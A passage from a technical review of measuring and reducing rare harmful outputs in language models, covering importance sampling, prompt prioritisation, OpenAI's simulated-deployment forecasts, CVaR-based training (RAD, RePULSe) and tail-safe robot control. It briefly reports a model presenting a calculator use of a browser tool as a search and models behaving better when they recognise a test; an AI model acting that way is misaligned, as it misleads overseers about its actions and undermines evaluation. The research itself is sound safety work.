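The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by ordinary sampling takes thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If q(x) is the probability that the less safe version gives answer x, p(x) the probability that the model under test gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

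(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the model under test gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the less safe version once in five, and that each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the less safe version. Of 500 answers sampled from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the model under test instead, there would be no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

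With equal weights, as in this example, ordinary sampling would need more than a million answers to be as precise. Real weights vary, so the advantage is smaller. On the 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions.

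The formula is correct on average as long as the less safe version can produce every answer the original can, but a single estimate can still mislead. Suppose half the harmful answers in the example are of a kind that the less safe version gives only once in 100,000 times. A developer who samples 500 answers will see none of this kind 99.5 percent of the time and will estimate the risk at half its true value. The rare sample that includes one such answer will give an estimate of about 1 in 100, which is 100 times too high.

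Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. This check cannot confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's risk of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could verify. They also needed access to the models' weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

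Even an accurate estimate for one query may not hold for a close paraphrase. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. Estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst risk among the rest well. However, the rewordings were split at random, so both groups probably included versions of the same request, which makes the prediction easier.

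One can also reweight situations instead of answers. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Earlier training versions fell more often, so the researchers used those falls to learn which starting positions were dangerous. By choosing positions this way, they found a fall after a median of 33 attempts. Sampling dangerous positions more often and reweighting the results also gave unbiased estimates of the overall failure rate. The approach becomes inefficient if the final agent fails in ways its earlier versions did not.

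### Which prompts to test repeatedly

A developer without access to a model's weights can still sample some prompts many times, but must choose which ones. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled 5 answers to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised around risks named in AI policies. In a separate run, they sampled 150 answers to each prompt.

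| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Sampling more answers per prompt hardly changed the average failure rate but revealed two to three times as many prompts that could fail. This qualifies a claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) that testing with a single sample systematically underestimates the risk of failure. A small test will often contain no failures by chance, but the average over one answer per prompt is not biased. Sampling few answers per prompt is, however, a poor way to identify which prompts are dangerous. A developer can't avoid the problem by lowering the temperature, which makes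 the model's answers less random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failures became rarer at lower temperatures but did not disappear.

To choose prompts for deeper testing, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the outcomes of the 5-answer run and the wording of the prompts. They used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25.4 percent of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7 percent of Gemma's, compared with the 10 percent expected in a random tenth. The simpler method of choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed did almost as well, finding 24.0 and 16.8 percent.

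The improvement is useful but leaves about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures undiscovered. Both rankings also rely on resemblance to known failures, so a prompt that is dangerous for a new reason ranks low. Because the ranking selects risky prompts, the failure rate among those prompts overstates the average rate unless one reweights the results.

### What laboratories report

OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include estimates of how often failures will occur in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. OpenAI takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often an automated grader finds each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it compares these forecasts with the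 rates in real traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real tools, which engineering might fix. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

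A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, and taking more samples from an artificial test doesn't fix this. Replaying real conversations helps because the model is less likely to recognise them as a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. For rarer failures, OpenAI relies on adversarial testing and targeted analysis. These can reveal that a failure is possible but don't usually show how often it will happen.

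OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056 percent of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy before other safeguards act, and warns that some of its estimates have significant biases. In replayed internal coding work, the second-highest level of misalignment occurred in 0.01 percent of cases, and the highest level did not occur. OpenAI says elsewhere that it used 120,000 coding sessions to simulate this deployment. If the monitor graded all of them and missed no cases, a count of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of 1 in 40,000.

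OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor. It warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also gives scores on deliberately difficult prompts, which it notes do not represent average traffic. These scores help compare models, but multiplying them by the number of users does not give an expected number of failures.

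A reported zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number and kind of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts. The bound of 3/N does not apply directly to such counts, because attempts at one task are not independent samples of everything the model might do. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials or the rounding rule, the figure may even be a nonzero rate rounded down. The paper used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so its examples do not show how common each way of counting is.

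### Comparing the methods

The methods estimate different quantities, so a low figure from one does not contradict a high figure from another.

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | Cost | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Highest plausible average rate | Test queries resemble those in use | About 3 million clean trials for a rate of 1 in a million | Too high by design, but too low if the test queries are too easy |
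| Line through the highest scores | Risk of the worst query among many | The tail is straight and the sample includes every dangerous kind | An elicitation probability for each of hundreds of queries or more | Somewhat high if the assumptions hold, too low if a dangerous kind is missing |
| Fine-tuning for a predictable tail | The same, for the changed model | Training includes the rare kinds | Fine-tuning and large sets of scored prompts | Smaller errors for familiar kinds, too low for new ones |
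| Importance sampling | Risk of a single query | The less safe version produces the same harms often enough | Hundreds of answers, plus the model's weights | Right on average, but usually too low if it seldom produces one of the harms |
| Selective repeated testing | Which prompts can fail | Prompts that fail resemble each other | A few answers to every prompt and many to some | Misses unusual failures |
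| Replaying conversations | Average rate in ordinary use | Future conversations resemble recent ones | Large samples and access to real conversations | Either direction, and cannot measure the rarest failures |

The most dangerous error is missing an entire kind of harm, because it makes the estimate look reassuring. If more queries from the same source don't reveal the missing harm, a few hundred from a new source might. Developers can also choose between estimation methods with a score that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, such as the one proposed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). That score stays finite when a method estimates exactly zero, whereas a logarithmic error would be infinite.

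Importance sampling works well with the line through the highest scores because it supplies the probabilities that the line extrapolates. Errors in those probabilities partly carry over into the forecast. If every probability in the worked example were really ten times higher, the worst of a million queries would have an elicitation probability of 22 percent instead of 6.5 percent, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 3.4.

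## Training a language model against its worst outputs

A developer who finds rare harmful outputs will usually try to train the model not to produce them. One established method, Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. It maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. But a language model can stay below that limit and still occasionally produce an extremely harmful output.

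### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose every output from one policy has a cost of 1, while 1 in 100 outputs from another policy has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. Both policies have an average cost of 1, so a limit on the average treats them as equally safe.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outputs. If a fraction u of outputs cost no more than Q(u), then

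CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Over the worst 1 percent of outputs, CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 100 for the risky one. The size of this gap depends on α. Over the worst 10 percent, the risky policy's CVaR is 10, because nine outputs have zero loss for every one with a loss of 100.

If costs can't be negative, a limit on the average also limits the tail, though loosely. The worst fraction α of outputs contributes α times its CVaR to the average, so CVaR can be at most the average divided by α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning. With an average of 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 100, which the risky policy reaches. Guaranteeing a CVaR of 1 this way would require an average cost of at most 0.01. The bound doesn't apply to Safe RLHF, because its cost model can give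 harmless outputs negative scores, which can offset high costs of any size in the average.

CVaR is hard to estimate from ordinary samples because only the few worst outputs count. With 100 outputs, the estimate at the worst 1 percent is the highest cost among them. For the risky policy, 37 percent of such samples contain no costly output and give an estimate of 0, while the rest give 100. With 1,000 outputs, the estimate is the average of the ten highest costs, and it is still 70 or less about a fifth of the time.

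The estimates are also too low on average, at 63 with 100 outputs and 88 with 1,000. An equivalent formula explains why:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α },

where C is the cost and η a threshold. An estimate uses whichever threshold gives the lowest value on the sample, so on average it falls below the true minimum. The formula is useful in training because, for any fixed threshold, the expression in braces is an ordinary average. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use it to steer an image generator away from its worst outputs without changing the model's weights.

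Some reinforcement learning methods instead train a network to predict the whole distribution of costs. Its errors can also grow in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes is at most 1/√α times the root-mean-square error in the predicted quantiles. For the worst 1 percent, this bound allows a CVaR error ten times the quantile error.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

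*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), compares the policy in training with a reference policy, the same model before reinforcement learning. The new policy is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if, for every cost threshold, its outputs are no more likely than the reference's to exceed it. Equivalently, none of its cost quantiles is higher than the reference's.

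A policy that dominates another has no higher average cost and no higher CVaR at any level. But in many pairs, neither policy dominates the other. For example, the risky policy has lower costs than the steady one at 99 percent of quantiles and higher costs at the last 1 percent.

RAD therefore trains on a looser condition, which adds up the quantile improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount κ:

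∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

To apply it, one generates outputs from both policies, scores them with the cost model, sorts the costs and compares those of the same rank. This comparison changes abruptly when two costs change order. To smooth it, Chittepu and colleagues treat it as an optimal transport problem, which looks for the best way to match one set of costs to the other, and add a term that spreads each match over several costs. A fast iterative procedure then computes how much the total would increase if each quantile were lowered. During training, an output receives a bonus for every quantile at or above its cost, in proportion to that quantile's effect on the total. A multiplier on the bonuses rises while the total is below κ and falls once it is above.

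The condition adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose the reference is the steady policy and training turns it into the risky one. The cost falls from 1 to 0 in 99 percent of the quantiles, so the total improvement is 0.99. This satisfies the condition for a κ of 0.9, even though CVaR at the worst 1 percent has risen from 1 to 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the deteriorations to vanish, but report that they typically approach zero by the end of training.

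Weighting the quantiles can make the condition stricter about the tail. If all the weight is on the worst 1 percent, the risky policy's improvements elsewhere don't count, and it fails the condition. Chittepu and colleagues tried equal weights, all the weight on the worst 10 percent (the CVaR version), weight on a narrow band around the 90th percentile, and four schemes that increase the weight gradually towards the worst outputs.

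They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reward and cost models based on BeaverTails, a public set of judgements of helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models and a comparable limit on average cost. In the table, the cost model classifies which answers are safe. The next two columns show how GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data. The remaining comparisons were ties. The last column compares scores from the reward model. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

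| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55 | 11.5 | 68.1 | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 | 38.0 | 39.8 | Similar |
| RAD, band at the 90th percentile | 88 | 39.6 | 31.8 | Lower |
| RAD, worst 10 percent | 97 | 28.6 | 24.9 | Lower |
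| RAD, linear weights | 94 | 34.2 | 28.9 | Lower |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96 | 24.7 | 25.5 | Similar |
| RAD, power weights | 96 | 30.4 | 20.7 | Similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 | 28.0 | 19.9 | Similar |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD produces more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but the version with equal weights and the one with a band at the 90th percentile do not. The benefit comes from weighting the tail, and comparing distributions does not seem to help by itself.

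The CVaR version reduced unsafe answers from 7 to 3 percent. Its worst tenth of answers had a lower cost than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost over all answers was higher, which would be a step backwards under a limit on the average. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues suggest may be acceptable in medical or legal uses. Its lead on HarmBench was under 4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The power and exponential versions led by 8 to 10 points at similar helpfulness. This is better evidence that some protection of the tail is possible with little loss of helpfulness, though three runs of one small model are too few to establish how little.

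The worst 10 percent of outputs is still a broad tail. It is drawn from answers to all prompts, so it probably consists mostly of answers to the most provocative ones. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs makes up only 1 percent of it.

### Generating the outputs that training seldom sees

Weighting can't affect outputs that training never generates, and bad outputs become rarer as the policy improves. With 64 outputs per step, a 1-in-10,000 output appears about once every 156 steps. Training on CVaR alone doesn't avoid the problem, since a method that learns only from the worst 1 percent of outputs discards the other 99 percent.

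Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second language model to produce bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, changes the policy p in the direction

E_p[(r − b)∇log p] − γE_σ[∇log p].

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of outputs whose reward r is above a baseline b, the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, and lowers the probability of the rest. The second term, whose strength is γ, lowers the probability of outputs drawn from a distribution σ that favours low rewards:

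σ(s) ∝ p(s)e^(−βr(s)).

A larger β makes σ put more weight on low-reward outputs. Because σ also depends on p(s), it concentrates on bad outputs that the policy might really produce.

Suppose the policy gives a bad output with a reward of −5 once in 10,000 times, and a good output with a reward of 5 the rest of the time. With β = 1, 69 percent of the samples from σ are bad. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the bad output, the ordinary term lowers it with an average force of 0.001, the output's probability times the 10-point difference in reward. The second term adds a force of 0.69γ. Even with γ = 0.1, the second term is about 70 times as strong as the ordinary one.

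Nobody can sample from σ directly, so the second model, q, learns to approximate it. RePULSe generates outputs from q and weights each by p(s)e^(−βr(s))/q(s), as in importance sampling. Zhao and colleagues train q to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible, because RePULSe applies no extra penalty to kinds that q never produces. They also keep updating q as the policy changes.

The first test was small enough to calculate the result exactly. A small model, DistilGPT2, completed "This man is a" with at most two word fragments, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made swear words less likely, but their probability then almost stopped falling. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower final level, with nearly the same average reward.

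They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. They compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning methods, a version with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that sampled from the policy instead of q. Every method could generate the same number of outputs, but RePULSe used half of them for q, so its policy received only half as many updates.

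RePULSe gave the larger model a better overall trade-off between bad outputs and average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For the smaller model, it improved the trade-off where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with optimised nonsense added to the prompt, though that test used only ten prompts. The main evaluation used 50,000 answers per run for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger, so it is weak evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

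The advantage depends on training for long enough. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge and the standard methods did better with their full number of updates. They also expect q to be harder to train when the original model seldom produces bad outputs, because q then has few examples to learn from. A developer trying to remove the last rare failures from a well-trained model would face this problem. And if q is a capable model, a leak would release a system trained to be harmful.

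### Harm that the scoring model misses

Both RAD and RePULSe rely on a learned model to detect harm. If that model scores a dangerous output as ordinary, which can happen when only a few raters object to it, the output is left out of the tail that training is meant to control.

Suppose the cost model detects only half of the risky policy's dangerous outputs and gives the others a cost of 0. At the worst 1 percent, the measured CVaR is 50 and the true CVaR is 100. If training then removes all the detected outputs but none of the others, the measured CVaR falls to 0 while the true CVaR is still 50. A smaller α would not reveal the remaining harm, and RePULSe's second model would not be trained to find it. The same limit applies to training that makes a model's worst outputs easier to forecast.

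Chittepu and colleagues address this problem by testing on HarmBench with a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini. They used none of HarmBench's data to train or select their models, so the result is better evidence of safety than the cost model's own scores. But GPT-4o-mini is also a language model and may miss some of the same harms. HarmBench's requests are also openly harmful, so they don't test whether a model gives dangerous answers to innocent questions.

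In the small test of RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues counted swear words from a hand-picked list, a measure separate from the toxicity classifier. In the larger tests, "bad" meant a score below a threshold on the same reward model that guided training. They chose the threshold by reading outputs and set it low, so that most outputs below it were egregiously bad, and they acknowledge that it misses other bad outputs. The larger tests are therefore good evidence that RePULSe removes outputs that the reward model scores low, but weaker evidence that it removes harmful ones. A more direct test would have people read high-scoring answers before and after training and count the dangerous ones.

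### When the tail can be controlled at all

Even with perfect scoring, a policy might be unable to do its job without rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined this with simulated robots. The simulator directly counts violations, such as entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, so the measure of harm doesn't depend on a learned model. Each episode is one attempt at a task, lasting up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 violations. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if the ten episodes with the most violations averaged 25 or fewer.

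They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three tasks in which a robot has to find its way among hazards. In all nine combinations they report, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of them the average was also over budget, so the average alone would have revealed a problem. The ninth kept its average within the budget, at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes cost 139. Its return, a measure of success at the task, was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

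Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint on navigation tasks:

- pursuing the task only in situations from which the robot is predicted to stay safe,
- telling the policy how much of its budget remains and penalising it for overspending,
- setting the penalty according to the worst recent episodes,
- predicting the distribution of future costs for each action and penalising the upper tail.

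All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. This may be partly a failure of the training methods. In the simplest task, a robot that stood still away from the hazards would presumably incur hardly any cost, yet training produced policies that neither did the task nor stayed safe.

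The results were much better for locomotion, where a simulated body has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. The table shows results for OQ-SAC, a method that penalises the upper tail of predicted costs and explores promising actions. The first four tasks are locomotion and the last four are navigation. Returns can be compared only within a task.

| Task | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
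|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. Neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard algorithms in the comparison were tail-safe on any navigation task. The average cost on PointPush1 was misleading, since it was within the budget while the tail cost was eight times the budget.

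In single runs on two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, an ordinary limit on average cost was enough to produce tail-safe policies when Tetteh and Fleming trained with a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25. On HalfCheetah, however, the return was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. The explanation is partly circular, because if the ten worst of 100 episodes average no more than the budget of 25, at least 91 episodes must be within it. The informative part of the explanation is whether the safe episodes also succeed.

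The study varied the number of hazards in one navigation task to see what makes the difference. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 7 and the tail cost reached 397. The version with two hazards broke the pattern: 94 percent of its episodes were safe, but its return was about zero and its tail cost was 116. Each version was trained only once, and none was tail-safe, so the results don't identify the point at which control becomes possible. The study also can't separate the effect of scarce safe episodes from other differences between navigation and locomotion.

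A language model can refuse to answer, much as a navigating robot can stand still. Refusals are usually safe and easy to learn, so the model's tail may be easier to control than the robot's. How much helpfulness the model loses should then depend on how often a useful answer is also safe. Before tightening a limit, a developer could sample many answers to the prompts that account for most of the tail and count how many are both useful and safe. If almost none are, a stricter limit will mostly teach the model to refuse those prompts.
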